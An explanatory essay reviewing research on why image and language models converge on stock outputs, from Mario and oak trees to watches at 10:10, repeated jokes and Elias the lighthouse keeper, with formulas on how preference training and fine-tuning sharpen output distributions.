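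This method fails when the model draws Mario most of the time, because he is then the most typical result. Chiba-Okabe and Su acknowledge this problem and found that "Italian plumber" is strongly tied to Mario. In principle, the method could fail well before Mario reaches a majority. Suppose the distance is 0.1 between two pictures of Mario, 0.4 between two different new plumbers, and 0.5 between Mario and a new plumber. Among ten pictures with two Marios, a new plumber has the lowest score, 0.42 compared with 0.46. With three Marios, the scores are 0.41 for Mario and 0.43 for a new plumber, so the user gets Mario. This happens because the three Marios are much more alike than the seven new plumbers are.

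Chiba-Okabe and Su therefore combine genericization with the other remedies. A language model rewrites the prompt in several ways, so that no single phrase can tie every picture to the same character, and the image model excludes the likely characters. When the user had named a character, choosing the most generic picture reduced the number of known characters by more than half compared with using only one rewritten prompt and exclusions, and almost none appeared when the user had not named one. Because the method deliberately picks the most ordinary picture, a user who hoped for an inventive plumber gets something close to a prototype.

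## A request for a tree returns an oak

Unlike a request for a video game plumber, which has almost no familiar answer besides Mario, a request for a tree has many, including oak, maple, pine, willow and birch, and nothing in the request favors one of them. Parikh's census consists of 96 open requests like this one, so it is better suited to studying why a model keeps returning the same answer when many others would do.

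### Scoring one-word answers

Of the 96 prompts, 95 have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other is "Pick a word." Parikh sent each prompt to each of the 105 models eight times, apart from a few gaps, in a new conversation each time. One-word answers allowed Parikh to count exact matches. In a pilot with longer answers, a program that measured similarity had ranked Ernie 4.5 as the most unusual model, but only because of its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie was more conventional than most models.

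To score how unusual an answer is, Parikh compares it with the answers of all the other models. Suppose those models gave *N* answers to a prompt, *n(a)* of which were the answer *a*, and that *V* is the number of different answers, including any new ones from the model under test. The surprisal of *a* is

$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the other models are half as likely to give the answer. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

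For example, suppose the other models answered "oak" 23 times, "maple" 3 times and "pine" twice, and the model under test answered "oak" six times, "maple" once and "willow" once. Adding one to the other models' count for each of the four trees raises their total from 28 to 32. "Oak" then scores 0.4 bits (24/32), "maple" 3 bits (4/32) and "willow" 5 bits (1/32), and the tested model's eight answers average 1.3 bits.

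Across all categories, the averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were ones no other model gave. Models from the leading US labs averaged 1.54.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of all answers. "Sahara" accounted for 99 percent of the deserts, "quartz" for 98 percent of the minerals, "hammer" for 95 percent of the tools and "oak" for 95 percent of the trees. In the median category, the top answer had 58 percent. Answers were least concentrated for virtues, where "honesty" led with 23 percent. When any word was allowed, "serendipity" was far ahead of "apple", the next most common word at 5 percent.

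### Explanations that don't work

The top answer's share averaged 64 percent among the 87 models from larger labs and 56 percent among the other 18, so small or eccentric models do not account for the concentration.

The one-word limit doesn't explain the result for trees either. Parikh repeated the prompts without it and took the first answer in each reply, and "oak" still made up 95 percent of the answers. The limit did matter for people's names. Picasso made up 59 percent of the painters under the limit, but the most common painter without it was Vincent van Gogh, whose name doesn't fit into one word.

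How often a word appears in text only partly explains how often models give it as an answer. Parikh compared the models' answers with a list of word frequencies drawn from many kinds of text, and the top answer was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in ordinary text, yet 92 percent of the 828 vegetable answers were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato". If models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12 percent of the answers in its category instead of 63 percent. Within a category, more frequent words did generally get more answers (the average correlation was 0.30).

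Sharpening doesn't fix this explanation, because a sharpened frequency list would still favor potatoes over carrots. However, an exemplar model doesn't have to count every occurrence of a word. Many occurrences of "potato" are in recipes, where the word isn't used as an example of a vegetable. The model might instead count how often a text presents something as an example of its category, as in "vegetables such as carrots", which a general frequency list doesn't record. The census is therefore evidence against raw word frequency, but it doesn't settle the prediction about repetition.

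Some of the concentration must arise after retrieval, because it also occurs when the prompt lists every option and the model has nothing to retrieve. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models lists of equivalent options and told them to pick one at random. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and ran each task 50 times. On their index, 1 means an even spread and 0 means the same choice every time. For text tasks in English, the scores ranged from 0.78 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

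Parikh compared 25 models in the census with reasoning on and off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. Training seems to matter more than reasoning. In the open models that Parikh examined at each stage of training, most of the shift toward common answers came during supervised fine-tuning.

### People also say oak, but less often

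Twenty of the census's categories also appear in the 2004 update of Battig and Montague's category norms. Parikh compared the models' answers with the first member each person listed. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the top answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's.

| Request | Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
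| Tree | oak | 31% | 95% |
| Occupation | doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Fruit | orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

Occupations and countries are the exceptions. The people were American students, and most named their own country, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

The people listed as many members of each category as they could, while the models gave one answer at a time. The people were also a narrow group from around 2004, though a broader group would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap. Each person contributed one first answer, and each model contributed eight. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer accounted for 75 percent of the models' answers and 34 percent of the people's, a gap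 too large for these caveats to explain.

The arithmetic for oaks is consistent with the idea that models exaggerate human typicality, though the idea may not hold in general. Suppose that 31 percent of the answers in a model's memory are "oak" and that ten other trees share the rest equally. Cubing these weights raises the oak's share to 90 percent, and taking the fourth power raises it to 98 percent.

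But sharpening preserves the order of the answers, and the models' order differs from people's. Models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. After "apple", people most often say "orange", which models almost never say. Still, 92 percent of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had also given.

### Mustard, mango and durian

When a model doesn't give the most common answer, it usually gives the second most common one. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla 95 percent of the inventors other than Edison, and mangoes 77 percent of the fruits other than apples.

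This resembles the exemplar model's prediction that excluding the first choice yields the next strongest, although nobody excluded anything here. Some models have a different favorite, such as Claude Fable 5, which answered "mango" all eight times. The runner-up results show that different models rank the members of a category similarly, which a single stored average would not explain. An accurate sampler should also have returned a good number of oranges.

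A request for an unusual fruit comes closer to a real exclusion because it rules out apples and bananas. Parikh sent it to the 44 models in an earlier version of the census. They named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but 44 percent of the answers were "durian" and 34 percent were "rambutan". Adding "unusual" mostly changed which fruit was the most common answer. Durian is an everyday fruit in much of Southeast Asia, so the answer presumably reflects how writers in English describe it. A user who asks for something unusual in order to be original will probably get the same answer as other users who ask for it.

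Small changes of wording can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays nearly the same. "Name a gemstone" returned diamond 30 percent of the time, sapphire 27, ruby 21 and emerald 14. When Parikh asked the smaller group of 44 models for "a precious stone", the phrase in the human norms, 88 percent of the answers were "diamond". The new wording didn't exclude the other three, which are also precious stones by the traditional definition. If a model had one stored summary of the category, both phrases should lead to it. The result makes more sense if the words themselves act as a retrieval cue, and "precious stone" occurs especially often with diamonds.

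### An oak is a kind and Everest is an individual

In the census, "oak" and "Everest" are both one-word answers that models give about 95 percent of the time, although an oak is a typical kind of tree and Everest is a known individual.

In 24 of the 96 categories, the members are individuals:

- **People:** scientist, inventor, painter, composer, author, poet, philosopher, historical leader
- **Characters and gods:** hero, villain, mythological god
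- **Places and constellations:** city, country, landmark, river, island, lake, mountain, desert, constellation
- **Organizations and brands:** company, brand, car brand, sports team

A few others, such as languages, holidays and board games, could go either way. Nearly all the rest ask for kinds of thing.

Parikh lists the twelve categories with the most concentrated answers. Models answer five of them with individuals (Sahara, Orion, Everest, Zeus and Toyota) and seven with kinds. A model can therefore concentrate just as strongly on a kind as on an individual, so strong concentration alone is not evidence for stored individuals.

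A prototype account works well for oaks, hammers and carrots, which are plausibly close to the average of their categories. It works badly for Everest, the highest mountain on Earth, and the Sahara, the largest hot desert, because both are far from average. An exemplar account can explain both the famous individuals and the shared runners-up, but to cover "oak" it has to treat a whole kind of tree, not a particular tree, as one stored item. If it instead adds up many remembered trees, as MINERVA 2 does, it predicts the same typical answer as a prototype account.

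This test puts the sampling account at a disadvantage because an invented member, such as a made-up mountain, would be a wrong answer. The account can predict only that answers will vary among existing members, which they do for virtues, smells and sounds, but not for trees.

"Serendipity" doesn't fit any of the three very well. It is neither an average word nor a common one. Perhaps "pick a word" resembles the way people ask each other for a favorite word, and "serendipity" is a popular favorite. The model would then be answering a narrower question than the one in the prompt.

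### Watches at ten past ten

A picture of a watch has to show a particular time, which the word "watch" doesn't specify, and image models usually draw ten past ten. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, prompted 52 image models for pictures of three identical clocks or watches without mentioning a time. All three showed about 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures.

Advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, and Cazzaniga cites a psychological experiment in which that time produced a more positive emotional response to the product. Image models presumably learned to show 10:10 from advertising photographs, although Cazzaniga didn't examine any training data. A working watch shows 10:10 for only about two minutes a day, so if the models have a prototype here, it is of watch photographs rather than watches.

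Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One version of the prompt gave the times in digits, another described where each hand should point, and a third added a simple drawing of the dials, which two of the models could not accept.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
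| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description and drawing | 75% | 2% |

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time from text alone. Given only text, MAI Image 2.5 and two versions of Flux.2 set every clock to 10:10 regardless of the time requested. With the drawing attached, MAI Image 2.5 got all nine of its pictures right, so it was clearly able to draw other times. AI models also read the clocks in this study. Two of them agreed on 96 percent of the dials, but Cazzaniga notes that both could have made the same mistake.

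In an earlier trial run, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The models evidently processed the request as text without connecting it to the position of the hands. This may be because captions rarely mention the time on a watch. If the models work by retrieving exemplars, "2:35" can retrieve a watch at 2:35 only if training has linked the two. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that 10:10 was the most common result when the requested times varied, appearing in 34 percent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 48 percent from Flux.2.

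Like Mario's cap, the default position can't decide between the theories, because most of the photographs probably share it.

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured the difference between what a model draws by default and what it can draw on request. For 30 everyday objects, they compared prompts that left out details such as color and material with prompts that specified them. One older model drew refrigerators in few colors by default but could produce many others when asked. Larger models generally followed specific requests better and varied less without them. The team could inspect the training pictures for one model, and the variety in those pictures correlated at 0.85 with the variety in the model's default output. This is good evidence that defaults come largely from training data, at least for that model.

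Defaults also affect how models draw people. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) shows that four image generators responded to neutral prompts with the same stereotypes, including a male politician and a thin woman trying on a dress.

### Wine glasses that stay half empty

For years, image models were known for failing to draw a completely full wine glass. People seldom fill a wine glass to the brim, so photographs of full ones are rare. In July 2025, *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, from Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback, reported that Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still couldn't do it. GPT-4o drew glasses that were almost full and sometimes full to the brim. Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* had already relayed one user's success with GPT-4o that spring.

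Some models probably still have this problem. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, has a late-2026 page called *Media benchmarks* that still uses a brimming glass of white wine to test whether a model follows the prompt or falls back on its usual output. The test would be pointless if every model passed. The best current models probably do pass, since GPT-4o often could in 2025, but neither source counts successes over many attempts.

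Rapidata also taught Stable Diffusion to draw full glasses without finding any photographs of them. In each round of training, the model drew pairs of pictures, and people chose the better one using a list of criteria that included fullness. After 12,800 pairs, the glasses looked much fuller. This suggests that the model could already draw full glasses but was unlikely to, because they were scarce in its original training data.

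With a different training method, Rapidata got full glasses, but their contents looked more like beer. In photographs, a glass filled to the top usually contains beer. The unrequested beer seems to have come along with the requested fullness, as an exemplar model predicts, but a sampler that had learned to associate full glasses with beer would make the same mistake.

### Captions and pictures in a loop

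A preference for typical pictures can be hard to see in a single output. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, made it visible by running two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, the model LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, using 100 very different starting prompts at each of seven temperatures.

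One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to the library itself, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red. Other loops ended on stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or palace interiors. Most of the change happened in the first 20 or so rounds. Raising the temperature made the descriptions vary more from round to round, but the loops ended in much the same scenes. When Hintze and colleagues tried 16 combinations of four image generators and four captioning models, the loops again settled on generic pictures.

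A strong result like this doesn't require a strong preference in each round. Let *a* be the chance that an unusual scene turns into a stock scene during one round, and *b* the chance of the reverse. In the long run, the share of stock scenes is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With invented values of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.01, this comes to 95 percent, and a loop that starts with an unusual scene has a 94 percent chance of being on a stock scene after 20 rounds. Yet at these values, the models preserve an unusual scene four times out of five in any one round. The loops are good evidence of which way the models drift, but they greatly exaggerate the drift in a single request. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that some longer loops suddenly switched to a different stock scene after several hundred rounds, which a small *b* would also explain.

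Hintze and colleagues sort the final descriptions into 12 motifs, but this grouping is loose, because their method would divide any collection into groups and the number of groups depends partly on judgement. One motif covers both landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The drama may come partly from the instructions, which told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms". The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed per round, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2 percent, so a plainer instruction might have led to different scenes.

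*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that, in a similar loop, successive pictures were quite alike from the second round onward. Hintze suspects that the stock scenes come mainly from the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph. The scenes are typical kinds, like the oak, and nothing in the study suggests that the loops ended on particular stored photographs. The descriptions kept changing slightly even after a loop had settled, and nobody compared the final pictures with the training set.

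## A request for a joke returns the same joke

In early 2023, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten differently worded requests and a new conversation each time. About 90 percent of the 1,008 jokes were versions of the same 25, and the top four made up half. The most common, which came up 140 times, was about a scarecrow that won an award for being "outstanding in his field".

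All 25 jokes were already on the internet in exactly the same words, which suggests that ChatGPT learned them from its training data. They are much shorter than the fifty tokens usually needed to count as a copy, and outsiders can't search the training data, but it is hard to believe that the model came up with the scarecrow joke independently. Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that ChatGPT was picking from a list that its developers had written. If it had picked from a list of 25 with equal odds, each joke would have come up about 37 times, but the thirteen least common came up fewer than 20 times each. This doesn't rule out a list with unequal odds.

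Jokes are a better test of exemplar models than trees are, because a pun depends on its exact words. An average of a thousand jokes would keep the question-and-answer form and lose the pun. ChatGPT did produce a few outputs like that. In one, a man put his money in a blender because he wanted to make time fly, which combines a joke about money in a freezer with one about a watch in a blender. In another, ChatGPT was asked for a joke about cats and answered that a cat had put its paw in the air to catch a snowflake. An exemplar model predicts that this request would return one particular cat joke. But Jentzsch and Kersting picked the cat example by hand, so it doesn't show how often narrower requests like this one fail to return a stored joke.

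Later assistants did return a single joke when given a narrower request. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies why tuned models repeat themselves, and Zhang and colleagues' post about the paper shows Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling exactly the same joke about coffee. This is one example, not a measurement. Similar training text could explain why all three models memorized the joke, but the internet has plenty of other coffee jokes, so it doesn't explain why none of the models told a different one. Either the base models already strongly favored this joke or a later stage of training made them favor it.

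### If raters prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues think much of the problem comes from the people whose ratings guide preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters score a familiar joke slightly above an equally good unfamiliar one, preference training will push the model toward the familiar one.

They write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

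$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$$

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so makes no difference. Here *r*_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref is the probability that the model would have given it before preference training, which serves as a measure of familiarity. The number α is the strength of the raters' bias.

Preference training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible solution to this task is known to be

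$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Substituting the biased reward turns the familiarity term into another power of π_ref, because exp(α log π_ref / λ) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/λ. The result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Their probabilities are proportional to the starting probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/λ, which is greater than 1 whenever raters are biased toward the familiar. This is the same sharpening as in the earlier example of retrieval from memory.

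Suppose a model has three equally good coffee jokes, which it tells 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time before preference training.

| Power | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

The joke that comes to dominate is always the one the starting model told most often. The other two are still in the model, but a user would have to ask many times to see them.

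To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer rated more helpful tended to be the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

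I expect some of this reflects a real difference in quality, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing is probably also more predictable.

 Correctness also means little for a joke, so the dataset can't show directly how raters treat two equally funny ones.

The estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, this reduces α from 0.57 to about 0.03. With λ = 0.1, the power is about 1.3, and the probability of joke A rises only from 50 to 55 percent. With λ = 0.001, the power is about 30, and the model returns joke A almost every time. A bias of the measured size could cause anything from a slight preference to a complete collapse, depending on how strongly training penalizes change.

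### Asking for five jokes at once

If the other jokes are still in the model, a different request might produce them. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several jokes and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. They argue that the most typical reply to such a request is a varied set of jokes, whereas the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke.

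On poems, stories and jokes, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, going by a program that compares the meanings of texts. Human judges also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| List of five | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| List with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

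For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added very little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. When asked for as many answers as possible to simple questions, up to 1,000, GPT-4o covered 94 percent of the answers without probabilities and 92 percent with them. A small Llama model covered 97 percent without them and 98 percent with them.

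An exemplar model would explain the success of plain lists quite well. Each new joke has to differ from those already on the list, so the model has to move on to the next strongest one each time.

The probabilities may still reflect what the model has stored. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for US states, they kept getting the same few, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the states, averaged over ten tries, closely matched how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. The model's direct answers were therefore far more concentrated than the frequencies it could report.

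This is good evidence that narrowing affects the answers a model gives more than the answers it has stored. It is weaker evidence that biased raters caused the narrowing, because asking for a list should help whatever the cause, as long as the model still has the other answers stored.

### Rewards that favor a single answer

Preference training could also narrow a model without any bias toward familiar text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same best solution and compare two answers, *a* and *b*:

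$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\lambda}\right)$$

When λ is small, a small difference in reward produces a large difference in probability. With λ = 0.001, if one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, training leaves the ratio as it was in the starting model, so it neither narrows the choice nor corrects an existing imbalance.

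A reward model scores each joke separately, so two jokes are unlikely to get exactly equal rewards. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores agreed with the average human rating noticeably less well when the answers were of similar quality. Meaningless differences in score between equally good jokes could therefore decide which one the language model tells.

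*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. It argues that the KL penalty only limits the collapse, and that developers have to tune its strength carefully. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability, so that common answers receive less. With three equally good jokes and no KL penalty, the model should then tell each a third of the time.

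Under these accounts, arbitrary differences in reward could make any of the jokes win, including joke C, if λ is small enough, whereas the biased raters in Zhang and colleagues' account favor the joke that was already the most common. Comparing a model's most common answers before and after training can help distinguish the two explanations.

### Fine-tuning or preference training

Parikh compared open models at each stage of training by giving them the census's 96 one-word requests, 20 times per request. The table shows how often each model gave the most common answer among the 105 models in the main census.

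| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three, the largest change came during supervised fine-tuning, before training on raters' preferences. This change is partly an artifact, because base models often don't answer the question. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the models assigned to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of the categories, compared with 17 percent by chance.

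For OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left this figure at 68 percent but raised the common answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 44 to 58 percent. If the other candidates split the rest equally, that is like raising the base model's probabilities to a power of about 1.4. Fine-tuning mostly kept the same top answers and made them more probable, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula, but without preference training.

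"Serendipity" is an exception. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 answers to "pick a word". After fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14 percent, and the later training stages reduced its share to 7 and then 2 percent. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those examples include a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. Parikh treats this as a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without those examples. The two smaller models never gave the word at any stage.

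*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) concludes the opposite, that preference training causes the loss. Liu asked models questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted how often ten answers to a question were all essentially the same. For one series of models, this happened on none of 200 questions with the base model, three (1.5 percent) after fine-tuning and eight (4 percent) after preference training. For the Tülu 3 series, it happened on only one question (0.5 percent) after preference training.

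The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu counts only cases where all ten answers match. If a model gives one answer 54 percent of the time, that answer will fill all ten places only about once in 500 tries, so the jump from 23 to 54 percent in Parikh's table would hardly change Liu's count. An answer given 95 percent of the time, like "oak", would produce ten matches in 60 percent of tries. TruthfulQA questions also have correct answers, so a model that repeats itself there may have learned the right one.

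Liu also has evidence that doesn't depend on complete collapse. The average uncertainty about the next token fell from 1.18 to 1.06 with fine-tuning and then, more sharply, to 0.78 with preference training.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that fine-tuning and preference training both reduce diversity. On a poem task, the diversity score of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 after fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. The first drop is larger in points, but each stage roughly halved the score. Biased raters can't explain the fine-tuning drop, although the people or models that wrote the example answers may also have favored familiar ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that the stage with the largest loss varies between model families.

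Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from the format of the request. A tuned assistant receives each request inside a template with special markers that show who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that these markers narrow the range of answers a model gives to open-ended requests, and that the answers remain similar even at high temperatures.

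### How alike are different models' answers?

Jiang and colleagues claim that models generally give similar answers to open-ended requests, and the shared coffee joke is an extreme case. They took 100 such requests, based on what users had typed to a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings. For 79 percent of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

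These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the program usually scores two answers that express different ideas. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times that share, so the objection doesn't explain the whole effect.

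In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers. Of these, 90 percent contained a river and only 3 percent anything related to weaving, while the rest used a variety of rarer comparisons. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than it suggested. Jiang and colleagues now describe the clusters only as visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot of the data.

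Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so many might make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. For now, one-word answers and jokes repeated word for word are better evidence of convergence than similarity scores, because anyone can see whether two responses match.

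### What the remedies show about the cause

Changing how a program draws tokens mostly doesn't fix the narrowing, which suggests that the drawing method isn't the only cause. In Liu's tests, 38 percent of questions still got a single answer after the temperature was raised to 1.5. Jiang and colleagues found the 61 percent of pairs above 0.8 while using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this method had never been shown to work, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies that don't change the model's training.

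They tried rewording the request instead, with 15 models and 12 topics for metaphors. One version told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified. The number of different ideas hardly rose, from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The request for an unusual fruit likewise made the most common answer less frequent without adding much variety.

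Changing how models are trained tests the causes more directly. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the rewards for good answers that the starting model rarely gave, to make all good answers equally likely. This increased diversity without reducing quality, which supports their claim that the usual training objective contributes to the lack of diversity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several other methods, including one that favors rare but good answers in preference training and one that fine-tunes a model on many valid answers to the same request.

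The most informative result on fine-tuning comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical, and divided the model's figure by the figure for people:

$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here *q(a)* is the probability that the model gives answer *a*, and *p(a)* is the share of people who give it. An *R* above 1 means that the model's answers repeat more often than people's do. If people told the three coffee jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, two people would tell the same joke 38 percent of the time. If a model cubed those probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1, two of its answers would match 64 percent of the time, so *R* would be about 1.7.

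Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with typical values of *R* between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 when fine-tuned on enough data. They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, scoring similar programs as partial matches. On these problems the models began between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people, and fine-tuning moved both the high and low values toward 1. They also prove that the difference between a model's chance of a match and people's can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that learns the distribution of human answers accurately enough must therefore also learn how varied those answers are.

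Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the spread of answers in its examples, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the model. The census's large step at this stage probably reflects what developers put in the examples, perhaps because many come from other models with the same favorites. Skobelev and colleagues had many people's answers to each question, which a typical fine-tuning set lacks. Choosing a survey answer is also much easier than writing a joke, and nobody has yet run the same experiment with a few thousand human jokes about coffee.

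## A request for a story returns Elias the lighthouse keeper

Chatbots from competing companies write stories about Elias the lighthouse keeper. He has no known original, unlike ChatGPT's scarecrow joke, which was on the internet before ChatGPT told it. May's *Meet Elias Thorne, top 50 oncology author* describes asking eight models from different labs for a ten-sentence story. Four wrote about a lighthouse keeper, and two of those four named him Elias. Gemini returned the same ten sentences both times it was asked.

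Hamilton and Mimno studied the pattern on a much larger scale. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo reasoning model five versions of the request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times each.

### Eleven words

88.3 percent of the 20,000 stories contain at least one of 11 words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are jobs (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), and the last is "lighthouse".

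To build the list, Hamilton and Mimno had another language model pick out the names, settings and jobs in every story. They split phrases into single words. For each story, they kept one word of each type, choosing the one most common across the whole collection. They dropped words that fewer than half of the models used, which left 663. They then used changepoint analysis, which looks for places where a curve changes abruptly, to separate the few very common words from the rest.

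Some of the 88.3 percent is due to how the words were chosen, since the most common words in any collection of stories would cover a good part of it. The figures for individual words are more informative. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2 percent of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and "Elias" in 26.5 percent. At least one of these three is in 66.6 percent, as *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) correctly reports. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* misreported this as Elias the lighthouse keeper appearing in two-thirds of all stories, which is impossible if only about a quarter mention Elias.

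### Where the words could have come from

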